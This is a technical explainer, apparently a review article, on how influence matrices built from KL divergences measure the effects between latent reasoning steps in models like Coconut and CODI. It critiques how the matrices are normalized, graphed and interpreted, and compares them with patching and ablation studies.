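Li and colleagues' measure also adds up exact next-token divergences, but along the gold answer instead of an answer sampled from the baseline run. The result is exact for that answer but doesn't estimate the whole-answer divergence. In the example with A and B, the whole-answer divergence is 0.703 nats, or 0.352 per token. A gold answer that starts with A gives 0, although the intervention has reversed the model's preferences after B. A gold answer that starts with B gives 1.758 nats, or 0.879 per token. Neither matches the whole-answer divergence, and repeating the measurement with the same gold answer would return the same number each time.

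In the chain-rule sum, the measure gives every prefix of the gold answer a weight of 1, however unlikely the baseline run was to reach it, and every other prefix a weight of 0.

The researcher can correct the first of these departures without running the model again, by multiplying each position's divergence by the baseline probability of the gold tokens before it. The weighted sum can't exceed the whole-answer divergence, because the terms it leaves out are never negative. In the earlier example where the wrong answer was 340, the weighted sum with separate digits is $0.017 + 0.85 \times 0.425 \approx 0.378$ nats, the same as when 360 is a single token. The match is exact because the intervention didn't change what follows any other first digit. In general, the weighted sum still omits changes on other paths.

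The measure misses more when the answer is longer. At each position of the gold answer, it compares the full next-token distributions, so if 240 is a single token, the measure includes its rise from 0.15 to 0.50. It misses only what would come after a token that isn't in the gold answer. Li and colleagues also calculate influence matrices for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where the answer is one letter. Almost nothing comes after that letter, so the measure misses very little. It misses more with Qwen3, which splits 240 into separate digits, and when answers are a sentence or longer, the gold answer could be a tiny part of what the model might write.

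The baseline run's probability of giving the gold answer also matters. If it is 95%, the other paths have a combined weight of 5%, though the divergence along them could still be large. If the model normally gets the question wrong, the measure mostly describes text the model wouldn't have written. Feeding in the correct tokens also distorts the measure in a separate way, by preventing early mistakes from building up.

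Li and colleagues describe the matrix as a more stable proxy for influence between steps than one based on sampled answers. This claim is reasonable for short answers, but stability is easy to get by looking at only one path, and it doesn't show that the proxy closely approximates that influence.

### Between one path and all of them

A researcher who wants the whole-answer divergence can score several answers sampled from the baseline run, using exact next-token divergences as Amini and colleagues do. Each extra answer requires one more forward pass per run, since the latent steps don't change. In the example with A and B, ten samples would reduce the standard deviation from 0.86 to 0.27 nats. That is still noisy for one question, but the errors average out over questions because the estimate is unbiased. Dividing each sample's total by its own length would bias the estimate when answers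 differ in length, so it is safer to average the totals before dividing by the average length.

For short answers, it may be better not to sample. The researcher can list the baseline run's most probable answers, score each one, and add up the divergences at all the prefixes they cover. Each shared prefix is counted once, and each divergence is weighted by the baseline probability of its prefix. The result has no sampling noise and can't exceed the true value. In the example, an answer starting with A and one starting with B cover everything. For the employee problem, scoring 360, 240 and 180 would cover 95% of the baseline run's answers.

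Another option is to keep sampling but use the same random numbers in both runs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare different models. The sampler adds a random number to the log-probability of each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total. In practice, sharing the random numbers means running both models with the same seed. Each model's answer distribution stays the same, but the two models now tend to be right or wrong together.

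Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability 0.70 in the baseline run and 0.65 in the intervened run. With independent sampling, only the baseline run is correct in 24.5% of pairs, and only the intervened run is correct in 19.5%. The shift of 0.05 is the difference between these two much larger rates. With shared random numbers, only the baseline run is correct in 5% of pairs, and the reverse never happens. The standard error with 100 pairs falls from 0.066 to 0.022, which makes the shift detectable. Independent sampling would need about nine times as many answers to reach the same standard error.

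The reduction in samples needed is smaller when there are more possible answers. Comparing two small Llama models on multiple-choice computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. The theory applies to one-token answers, and the benefit probably shrinks in longer texts once the two runs have produced different words.

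Sharing random numbers also changes how often two sampled answers differ. If an unaltered run gives one answer with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.30, two independent samples from it disagree 42% of the time. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of the intervention. With shared random numbers, identical runs never disagree.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that when there are only two possible one-token answers, a researcher can calculate the difference exactly from their probabilities. Shared random numbers are therefore most useful when the model writes a long text after the intervention, such as written reasoning, because there are too many likely continuations to score one by one.

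## How are the numbers assembled into an influence matrix, and what does one cell show?

Each row of the influence matrix $W$ corresponds to an intervention step, and each column to a readout step. Cell $(t, s)$ holds the token-averaged KL for an intervention at step $t$ and a readout after step $s$, averaged over all test questions. Li and colleagues count only the cells where $t$ comes before $s$, so a six-step model has 15 cells, all above the diagonal.

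In pseudocode, for a model with $T$ latent steps:

```
W = table of zeros
for each question x with gold answer a:
    h = baseline_states(x, steps = 1..T)
    for s = 2 to T:
        P[s] = answer_distributions(x, h[1..s], a)
    for t = 1 to T-1:
        g = overwrite h[t], then recompute steps t+1..T
        for s = t+1 to T:
            Q = answer_distributions(x, g[1..s], a)
            W[t,s] += token_averaged_KL(P[s], Q)
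return W / number_of_questions
```

Calculating every cell separately would take 135 forward passes per question in a six-step model. This program takes 41, because it reuses each recomputed run for every later readout. The 1,319 GSM8K questions therefore take about 54,000 passes. The program must discard the answer text after each readout, since otherwise the model would have the correct answer in its context when it continued reasoning.

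The matrix has no row for the last step. A researcher can overwrite step 6 and score the answer immediately, but that result belongs on the diagonal, which the summaries below leave out. If a model did its most important work in step 6, none of the 15 cells would measure the effect of overwriting that step.

Li and colleagues presented the study at an ICLR 2026 workshop and at the main ICML conference that year. The ICML version appears to use the same divergence formula, the same average over questions and the same rule for turning the matrix into a graph.

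### Four summaries of the matrix

Two triangles of 15 numbers are hard to compare by eye, so Li and colleagues reduce each matrix to four numbers. They first divide every cell by the total:

$$\bar W_{t,s} = \frac{W_{t,s}}{W_{\text{total}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $W_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the cells above the diagonal, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each $\bar W_{t,s}$ is then a share of the total influence, and the summaries add up these shares in different ways:

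$$\text{Locality}(k) = \sum_{t<s,\; s-t \le k} \bar W_{t,s} \qquad\qquad \text{Span} = \sum_{t<s} (s-t)\, \bar W_{t,s}$$

$$\text{Early-out}(m) = \sum_{t \le m} \sum_{s>t} \bar W_{t,s} \qquad\qquad \text{Late-in}(m) = \sum_{s \ge m} \sum_{t<s} \bar W_{t,s}$$

Li and colleagues set $k=1$, so locality is the share of influence between adjacent steps. Span is the average distance in steps between intervention and readout. For their six-step models, early-out is the share of influence from interventions on the first two steps ($m=2$), and late-in is the share of influence at the last two readouts ($m=5$).

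Suppose a four-step model produces this matrix (invented values, in nats):

| | Readout after 2 | Readout after 3 | Readout after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overwrite step 1** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Overwrite step 2** | | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Overwrite step 3** | | | 0.15 |

The cells add up to 1, so dividing by the total changes nothing. Locality is $0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.75$. Span is $1 \times 0.75 + 2 \times (0.10 + 0.05) + 3 \times 0.10 = 1.35$ steps. Early-out for the first two steps is $0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85$, and late-in for the last two readouts is $0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60$.

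An early-out of 0.85 sounds like a model that depends heavily on its early steps. But early steps have more readouts after them, so they'd have a large share even if every cell held the same value. The summaries are hard to interpret without the values that such a uniform matrix would give:

| Summary | Example | Uniform, four steps | Uniform, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
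| Span | 1.35 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Early-out | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Late-in | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The example's early-out is very close to the uniform value for four steps. Its late-in of 0.60 is well below the uniform value, although 0.60 would be unremarkable in a six-step model.

Early-out and late-in also overlap. With six steps, each covers 9 of the 15 cells. Four cells count toward both, and only cell (3, 4) counts toward neither. The two summaries therefore add up to at least 1 minus that cell's share. If a paper reports high values for both, it may be counting the same few cells twice.

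Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a similar matrix for written reasoning but summarize distance by averaging the absolute scores along each diagonal. Each diagonal holds all the pairs the same number of steps apart. In the example, the averages are 0.25 for one step, 0.075 for two and 0.10 for three. A uniform matrix would give the same average at every distance, so readers don't need a separate comparison value to see whether influence decreases with distance.

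### What normalizing removes

Dividing by the total removes the scale of the effects. If every cell in the example were a thousand times smaller, the first would be 0.0004 nats instead of 0.40, and overwriting a step would barely change the predictions on a typical question. All four summaries would still be the same, provided $\epsilon$ is much smaller than the new total. Even if the interventions did nothing and the cells held only rounding errors, the program could still return a locality and a span.

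The template words can make a CODI model's raw values about half those of a Coconut model for the same change in the answer. If the intervention doesn't change the model's predictions for the template, this reduction is roughly the same in every cell, so dividing by the total mostly cancels it. Summaries that divide by the total are therefore safer than raw values for comparing the two kinds of model.

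A researcher can report the scale separately. Wei and colleagues do this for their own matrices with a score density, the average absolute score over all cells. The score density is about 0.17 nats for the example and 0.00017 nats for the smaller version.

### From matrix to graph

Li and colleagues also draw each matrix as a graph, with the steps as nodes and the cells as arrows from $t$ to $s$. To keep the graph readable, they drop every arrow whose value is below 0.1 times the largest cell value, then keep only the strongest remaining arrow leaving each step.

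In the example, the largest cell is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.04 and all six arrows pass it. Keeping only the strongest arrow from each step leaves 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. The resulting graph is a chain, although the longer arrows it omits had a quarter of the total weight.

If $W_{1,3}$ and $W_{1,4}$ both rose to 0.39, the graph would still be a perfect chain, but locality would be 0.47, below the 0.50 of a uniform matrix. If $W_{1,4}$ rose another 0.02 nats, to 0.41, the arrow 1→4 would replace 1→2, and the chain would become a graph with a long jump.

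The strongest-arrow rule also guarantees some short arrows. In a six-step model, step 5 can only point to step 6, and step 4 has two possible targets. If the cells in each row were in random order and all passed the threshold, an average of 2.3 of the five arrows would connect adjacent steps, and one graph in 120 would be a perfect chain. Long arrows from step 1 or 2 are more informative than short arrows from step 4 or 5, because the early steps have more possible targets.

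The threshold depends on the largest cell in the whole matrix, so one strong effect can hide weaker ones. If $W_{1,2}$ were 4.00 instead of 0.40, the threshold would rise to 0.40 and the other five arrows would disappear, even though their cells had not changed.

Li and colleagues calculate the four summaries from the full matrix, not from the graph, and also print the full matrices as heatmaps, which are better evidence than the graph. Anyone who relies on the graph could check its stability by repeatedly resampling the original questions with replacement and counting how often each arrow reappears.

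### Averaging over questions

Li and colleagues use the ordinary arithmetic mean over questions, which a few extreme values can dominate. The main alternative is to average the logarithms and convert the result back into nats, which gives the geometric mean. The two can rank cells in opposite orders. Suppose a researcher measures two cells on 100 questions:

| Cell | Divergence on each question (nats) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
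|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 on 98 questions, 9 on the other two | 0.190 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.10 on all 100 questions | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Cell A has nearly twice the influence of cell B under the arithmetic mean, but almost all of cell A's influence comes from two questions. Cell B has about nine times the influence of cell A under the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is suited to finding steps that matter a great deal on a few questions, and the geometric mean to describing a step's influence on a typical question.

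A single divergence of zero makes the geometric mean zero. To prevent this, the researcher has to set a minimum value for the divergences, and the choice of minimum affects the result.

Wei and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether to take logarithms. They tested two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method, because the method's paper describes taking the logarithm of each token's KL divergence but the released code doesn't. For each step of written reasoning, both versions rank the earlier steps and the parts of the question by importance. Wei and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked ones, up to a fifth of the total, and measured how far the log-probability of that step fell.

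On GSM8K, the version without logarithms scored 6% to 7% higher for three models and 64% higher for the fourth, Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence that the arithmetic mean over questions is better, because the logarithms apply to tokens within a step, not to questions. The test also gives higher scores for finding the largest falls in log-probability, which probably favors a measure that gives large shifts more weight.

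Li and colleagues average the matrices over questions before normalizing, so questions with large divergences have more weight in the summaries. Suppose that on each of nine questions the cells add up to 0.1 nats, all of it between adjacent steps, and on a tenth they add up to 9.1 nats, all of it between distant steps. Their method gives a locality of 0.09. Normalizing each question's matrix before averaging gives 0.90.

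Normalizing first also has a weakness, because it gives full weight to questions where the intervention had almost no effect. Researchers could leave out questions whose total falls below some minimum, or report both versions. If the two versions differ as much as in this example, no single number describes the model well.

### The answer at a step is not the step

The cell for step 1 and step 6 records how much intervening on step 1 changes the answer when the model stops after step 6. An arrow from step 1 to step 6 therefore doesn't measure the influence of step 1 on step 6. The answer can change even if step 6 doesn't, because the answer tokens can attend to step 1's position. Step 6 could also change considerably without affecting the answer.

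In their lay summary for ICML, Li and colleagues describe measuring whether "the model's answer or later internal states change". The influence matrix covers only the answer. To measure changes in the later states, a researcher would have to compare the state vectors, and a large change in a vector does not necessarily affect the answer.

This distinction affects how the matrix represents ordinary step-by-step calculation. Suppose a model works through the employee problem in order and reaches 360 only at step 6. If the reasoning stops after step 2, the baseline probability of 360 is 0.20, and overwriting step 1 halves it to 0.10. If the reasoning stops after step 6, the baseline probability is 0.90, and the same intervention halves it to 0.45. With all other answers grouped as one outcome, the divergence is 0.044 nats after step 2 and 0.453 nats after step 6.

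The cell for step 6 is ten times larger only because the intervention disturbed a more confident answer at that later readout. The graph rule would still choose the arrow 1→6 over 1→2. That arrow would suggest that the model skipped steps 2 to 5, although it used each of them in turn.

Comparing cells in the same column avoids this problem, because they share the same baseline predictions. If $W_{1,6}$ is larger than $W_{2,6}$, overwriting step 1 changed the model's predictions for the answer after step 6 more than overwriting step 2 did. The graph rule compares cells in the same row, which mixes the effect of the intervention with how well the model can answer at each stopping point.

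### A chain that looks like a set of jumps

The model recomputes the later steps, so each cell measures the change in the output when everything downstream responds to the altered state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this a total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when the other states keep their original values.

A simple relay shows how misleading this can be. Suppose step 1 of a four-step model works out the answer, each later step copies the state before it, and the answer text depends only on the latest step. If the researcher overwrites step 1 with zeros, steps 2, 3 and 4 copy the zeros. The prediction then changes by the same amount at every later readout, so $W_{1,2} = W_{1,3} = W_{1,4}$. Overwriting step 2 or step 3 changes the prediction by that same amount, so all six cells are equal.

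A perfect relay therefore produces exactly the uniform matrix. With six steps, its locality is 0.33, and two thirds of its weight falls on cells that appear to be long-range links, even though each step passes information only to the next.

Real relays probably lose some information along the way. If the divergence shrinks by a constant factor with each further step, the summaries for a six-step chain are:

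| Share of the effect kept at each further step | Locality | Span | Early-out | Late-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 2.18 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every row describes a chain with no direct long-range links. Locality reaches 1 only when an intervention's effect disappears one step after it first appears, which would be strange in a chain meant to carry results forward to the answer.

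Li and colleagues interpret low locality as a sign that information "can jump across steps". That may well be true of their models, but a good relay would also produce low locality.

The full matrix contains more clues than a single row. If only step 1 mattered and the answer drew on it directly, the first row would have high values and the others would be zero, unlike in a relay. But the full matrix can't always distinguish direct links from a relay. Suppose each step of another model holds a separate number that the answer needs and draws on directly, and no step depends on any other. If losing any one number disturbs the prediction equally, all the cells are equal, and the matrix is identical to that of the relay, where everything passes from neighbor to neighbor.

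The same ambiguity arises when researchers study the components inside a single forward pass. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace one component's output, describes two cases that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens that effect.

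### Holding the steps in between fixed

To separate a relay from direct links, the researcher can overwrite step 1 and put the baseline states back at the later steps instead of recomputing them. If the ordinary cell $W_{1,4}$ is 0.30 nats in both invented models, the two experiments give:

| Experiment, scoring the answer after step 4 | Relay | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite step 1, recompute steps 2 to 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
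| Overwrite step 1, restore steps 2 to 4 | 0 | 0.30 |

In a real model, the researcher has to restore more than the three state vectors. At each later step, the model's layers also compute intermediate results that depend on step 1 through attention and can affect the answer predictions. Once the researcher restores these too, from the values stored during the baseline run, any remaining divergence must come from the answer tokens attending directly to step 1's position. The model never produces this mixture of one overwritten step and several restored ones by itself, so a small remaining divergence is weak evidence of a direct link.

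This experiment isolates the direct effect of step 1 on the answer. Measuring its direct effect on a later step requires a different procedure, path patching, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes as four forward passes. The first two store the model's internal values for two different inputs. The third inserts the altered value of a chosen component (the sender), restores the other affected components, and produces a new value for a later component (the receiver). The fourth runs the model normally except for that new value.

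For latent steps, the researcher would overwrite step 1, restore steps 2 and 3, and record what step 4 becomes. They would then insert only that version of step 4 into an otherwise unaltered run and score the answer. This would measure how much step 1 affects the answer through its direct effect on step 4, which is close to what an arrow from 1 to 4 appears to mean.

Path patching has to restore the other components to isolate a direct effect. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that leaves them free to change, and states that the resulting score includes paths through intermediate components and "does not establish direct communication" between the two components it compares. A cell in the influence matrix does not establish direct communication either.

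Restoring the steps in between can also reveal links that the matrix misses. A cell near zero doesn't prove that two steps are unconnected, because later steps may compensate for a damaged one, making the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair inside language models.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect in written reasoning. They built one matrix by resampling, which measures the total effect of one sentence on another, and a second by blocking attention to a sentence, which they intended to isolate the direct effect. The two matrices were positively correlated in 19 of 20 reasoning traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect routes are shorter. Sampling noise probably accounts for part of the gap, but a correlation this low is still a good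 reason not to substitute one kind of matrix for the other.

Even blocking attention doesn't fully isolate the direct effect. The text of the sentences in between stays the same, but the model processes them without access to the blocked sentence, so its internal states for them change. Those changes can then affect its predictions for later sentences. Wei and colleagues remove a step, keep the later text and run the whole model again, so their matrices have the same limitation.

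Relays and direct routes can coexist in the same latent-reasoning model. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on problems that require evaluating a polynomial repeatedly, with each result feeding into the next step. On problems with two or three such steps, they could decode all the intermediate results across the latent steps, as in a chain. The last input took a separate, nearly direct route, and the model combined it with the intermediate results late in its computation. These problems are more strictly sequential than the grade-school math in GSM8K, where the balance between relays and direct routes may be different. But a long arrow in a CODI graph could reflect a relay, a direct route or both.

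## What has the measure found about how reasoning steps affect the answer?

Li and colleagues found that long arrows, which skip over steps, dominate their graphs of latent reasoning, while their graphs of written reasoning are nearly chains, in which each step leads to the next. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. For comparison, they trained models to write out their reasoning and divided the text into at most six steps, to match the six latent steps. They tested the models on GSM8K and on 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, but their main matrix results are for GSM8K.

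### Chains in text, jumps in latent reasoning

Every written-reasoning model has a locality of at least 0.6 on GSM8K, meaning that at least 60% of the measured influence is between neighboring steps. If influence were spread evenly over all pairs of six steps, the figure would be 33%. The latent-reasoning models have clearly lower locality, longer spans and a larger share of influence at the last two readouts. In the Coconut graphs, arrows often go directly from an early step to the last one. The CODI graphs also depart from a chain, but they have fewer of these arrows and vary more between base models.

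Li and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning sends information along a few long routes instead of passing it from each step to the next. The matrices are weaker evidence for this than the graphs suggest, because locality would also be low if each step passed information to the next with little loss. The latent steps may be passing information this way, with less loss than the written ones.

Overwriting a written step also differs from overwriting a latent one. Li and colleagues represent each written step by the last layer's output at its final token. In an ordinary language model, that output affects later positions only through the token the model picks next. They don't explain how the overwritten state reaches later steps. Zeroing a latent step replaces the model's next input, whereas zeroing the state at the end of "600\*30/100=180" leaves the number 180 in the text for later steps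 to use. Written reasoning could therefore look like a chain partly because the text limits how far the effect of overwriting a step can spread.

The number of steps in a solution could also affect the locality. Many GSM8K solutions have fewer than six written steps (the employee problem has three), and Li and colleagues treat the rest as absent. If the average counts the missing cells as zero, short solutions raise the locality. With three steps, two of the three cells connect neighbors, so even a uniform matrix would have a locality of 0.67. Averaging each cell over only the questions that have both steps avoids this problem, but the cells for late steps then describe only the longest solutions.

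### Long-range links in written reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment is the closest counterpart for written reasoning, but it measures how each sentence affects the later reasoning rather than a gold answer.

They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and ten difficult math problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions average 144 sentences, compared with at most six steps in Li and colleagues' study.

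Blocking attention could push the model into states it would never normally reach, so Bogdan and colleagues checked the results against resampling, which doesn't have this problem. The average correlation between the two methods was 0.20, which they call substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. But a correlation this low gives little reason to trust any single cell.

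One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four. The model's early reasoning leads toward 20, the count you get by allowing four binary digits for every base-16 digit. Sentence 12 introduces a recheck, and sentence 13 starts converting the number to decimal. Resampling shows that sentence 13 sharply raises the chance of a correct final answer.

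Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence doesn't show that sentence 13 matters, because the model hasn't done the conversion at that point. Across all 20 solutions, forced answers make calculations look most important, while resampling gives more weight to sentences that make a plan or express doubt.

Each readout in an influence matrix also makes the model answer immediately, so the early readouts could miss a latent step that sets up a calculation for later steps to finish.

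The attention-blocking matrix for the 66666 problem has peaks between sentences that are far apart. Blocking sentence 12 strongly affects sentence 43, where the model writes that 19 conflicts with its earlier answer of 20, and sentence 66, where it explains the mistake. A reasoning step can therefore depend on one written much earlier. Li and colleagues' written solutions are short lists of equations, which leave little room to return to an earlier idea. However, Bogdan and colleagues picked out these links from a single solution, so the links don't show how much of the total influence is long-range.

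### Changed answers and early stopping

Li and colleagues also measured the flip rate, which is how often zeroing one latent step changes the model's actual answer. It reaches around 10% to 20% or higher for several models on GSM8K, but mostly stays below 10% on CommonsenseQA. It is generally higher for Coconut than for CODI with the same base model, and lower for stronger base models. It varies from step to step, and in several cases peaks in the middle.

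The difference between the two datasets suggests that the models rely more on their latent steps for arithmetic. Part of the difference may come from the answer format. A disturbed calculation can produce many different numbers, and a change from one wrong number to another counts as a flip, while a CommonsenseQA question has only five options.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues stopped the latent reasoning after each step and had the model answer immediately. On CommonsenseQA, the share of questions solved rises quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. On GSM8K, the share often keeps rising toward the later steps, in several cases up to step 6. Stronger base models tend to solve more questions after a single step.

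These curves count a question as solved by step $k$ if the model answered correctly at any stopping point up to $k$, so they can never fall. A model that made a new random guess among five options at each stop would solve 20% of questions by the first step, 49% by the third and 74% by the sixth. Real models don't guess this way, but part of the rise could come from answers that are right at one stop and wrong at the next. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses a stricter test, which records the point after which the model's answer no longer changes.

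The rise on GSM8K may also explain some of the long arrows, since the divergence can be larger at readouts where the baseline predictions are more confident. This alone can't explain the contrast with written reasoning, because written reasoning also gets closer to the answer with each step.

### Do the models need their latent steps?

If a model answers just as well without its latent steps, an influence matrix is poor evidence about how it reaches its answers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI models with all the latent steps removed. They used GSM8K and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which categories something belongs to. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

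| Model | GSM8K, with latent steps | GSM8K, without | ProsQA, with latent steps | ProsQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2 | 12.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CODI, Llama | 44.6 | 23.5 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The models lose much of their accuracy on arithmetic and almost none on the logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same difference when they stopped the reasoning early. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent steps to reach their final answer, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of their steps.

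Removing the steps probably overstates how much they contribute to arithmetic, because these models were not trained to answer without them. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a Llama-based CODI model to answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning (*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*). On GSM8K, it scored 36.7% when answering directly and 41.6% with latent steps, a gain of about 5 percentage points, compared with the 21 points that Aswal and colleagues' Llama-based CODI model lost when its steps were removed. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were 67.2% when answering directly and 66.9% with latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models in the same way for logic puzzles. Coconut did no better with latent steps than without them, and CODI's results differed by at most 0.4 points.

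Aswal and colleagues also trained a version of Coconut that mixed the stages of its curriculum. With GPT-2, it scored 30.8% on GSM8K with latent steps and 39.1% without them. The model may have scored higher without latent steps because it wrote out its reasoning instead. Its curriculum included complete written solutions, and 39.1% is close to the 41.9% scored by a GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the latent steps were harmful.

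A model could also need latent steps but not their specific content. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this by swapping latent steps between questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Coconut's accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across four base models, swapping changed 8% to 23% of Coconut's answers and 53% to 75% of answers after written reasoning. However, the models had been trained on logic puzzles, so the latent steps had little chance to become useful for MMLU.

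Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, report a similar result but interpret it differently. Replacing a question's latent steps with those from another question changed only 2.5% of answers, while replacing written reasoning changed 95%. They emphasize that 48.3% of the latent replacements moved the model toward the other question's answer, which they describe as transferring a reasoning plan. If this figure counts the cases where that answer became more probable, chance alone could produce a figure of about 50%.

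*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) covers four methods, including Coconut and CODI, and reports that they bypass their latent reasoning to varying degrees.

Like Li and colleagues' flip rates, these studies indicate that latent steps matter much more for arithmetic than for multiple-choice questions. They also give reason to interpret the CommonsenseQA matrices cautiously, because the structural summaries leave out the size of the effects.

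### Influence without necessity

Changing a latent step can have a large effect on the answer even if the model doesn't need that step. Chang and colleagues found that removing all the latent steps changed 10.7% of answers, while a small edit to one early step, chosen to make the correct answer more likely, changed 24.1%. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues identified the directions within each latent step to which the model's predictions were most sensitive. Removing those directions didn't reduce accuracy, but amplifying them many times over changed answers in several models. A high value in an influence matrix therefore shows that the answer can respond to a step, but not that the model needs the step to answer correctly.

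Zeroing can also do more damage than removing the information in a step. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a model to choose chess moves after latent reasoning. Replacing all its latent steps with one fixed vector or with random noise had no detectable effect on how often its moves were legal, and removing the steps had only a small effect. Replacing them with zeros reduced the share of legal moves from 48% to 1% before reinforcement learning and from 61% to 9% after it. Losing the content of the steps can't explain these drops, because the fixed vector removed that content too.

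This could help explain why zeroing a single step in Li and colleagues' models sometimes changes more answers than removing every step did in Chang and colleagues' study. The models and training also differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues compared zeros with five other replacements on a CODI model and found similar patterns across steps, which suggests zeroing distorts the size of the effects more than how the steps rank by effect.

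Aswal and colleagues avoid zeros in an experiment that uses a close relative of token-averaged KL. They run the model on one question, then on a partner question with a different answer. They run the partner question again with some internal states from the original question pasted in, and calculate

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{partner}}}.$$

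Both divergences are measured from the original run's predictions and averaged over the answer tokens, excluding the fixed words before them. If the partner run is 4 nats from the original and pasting in the states reduces this to 1 nat, the recovery is 0.75. A value of 1 means the states fully restore the original predictions. Dividing by the partner run's divergence makes the result easier to interpret than a raw number of nats.

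On GSM8K with the GPT-2 models, pasting in one latent step recovered little, but pasting in all of them recovered more than any other group of positions for both Coconut and CODI. With Llama, pasting in all the latent steps still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut. On ProsQA with GPT-2, pasting in the latent steps recovered nothing, which fits the finding that the model doesn't need them for that task.

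Influence matrices change one step at a time, so they can miss the model's dependence on information that appears in more than one step. If two steps both hold the number 240, overwriting either one may leave the answer intact because the model can use the other copy. Both rows of the matrix would then have low values, even though the model needs at least one copy. Overwriting pairs of steps would reveal this dependence, and a six-step model has only 15 pairs.

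### Do the early steps matter most?

Chang and colleagues' removal experiment gives only weak support to their claim that the early latent steps are "critical causal hubs". Removing every step changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%, so keeping the first step prevented less than a fifth of the changes. Fewer answers change as they keep more steps, but this would also happen if every step mattered equally, because the run becomes more like the baseline.

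Liang and Pan have better evidence that early steps affect the answer, from a small CODI model trained on polynomial problems with two calculations. They changed a number needed for the first calculation, which made the model's answers wrong, then pasted in states from a run with the correct number. Pasting at the token just before the latent steps could restore accuracy completely. Pasting at the first latent step restored about 80%, at the second about 70%, and at later steps nothing.

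Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result from all six latent steps, but replacing it in the later steps no longer affected the answer.

Li and colleagues' results are mixed on which step matters most. The Coconut graphs often have arrows from early steps to the last one, but several flip-rate curves peak in the middle. Overwriting an early step can do more damage because the error reaches more later steps, but it also leaves the model more steps in which to recover the lost information from the question. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and the problem, so there is little reason to expect the same step to matter most in every case.

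### Where the intermediate results are

Cywinski and colleagues found specific roles for some of the steps in their CODI model. They used word problems that need exactly three calculations. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. When they converted the latent vectors into token probabilities, 8 stood out in the third vector and 16 in the fifth.

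They then tested whether the model uses these numbers by replacing the third or fifth vector with an average of the vectors from other problems. Accuracy fell noticeably when those problems had a different intermediate result, but didn't change when they had the same one. The same replacements at other positions had no effect.

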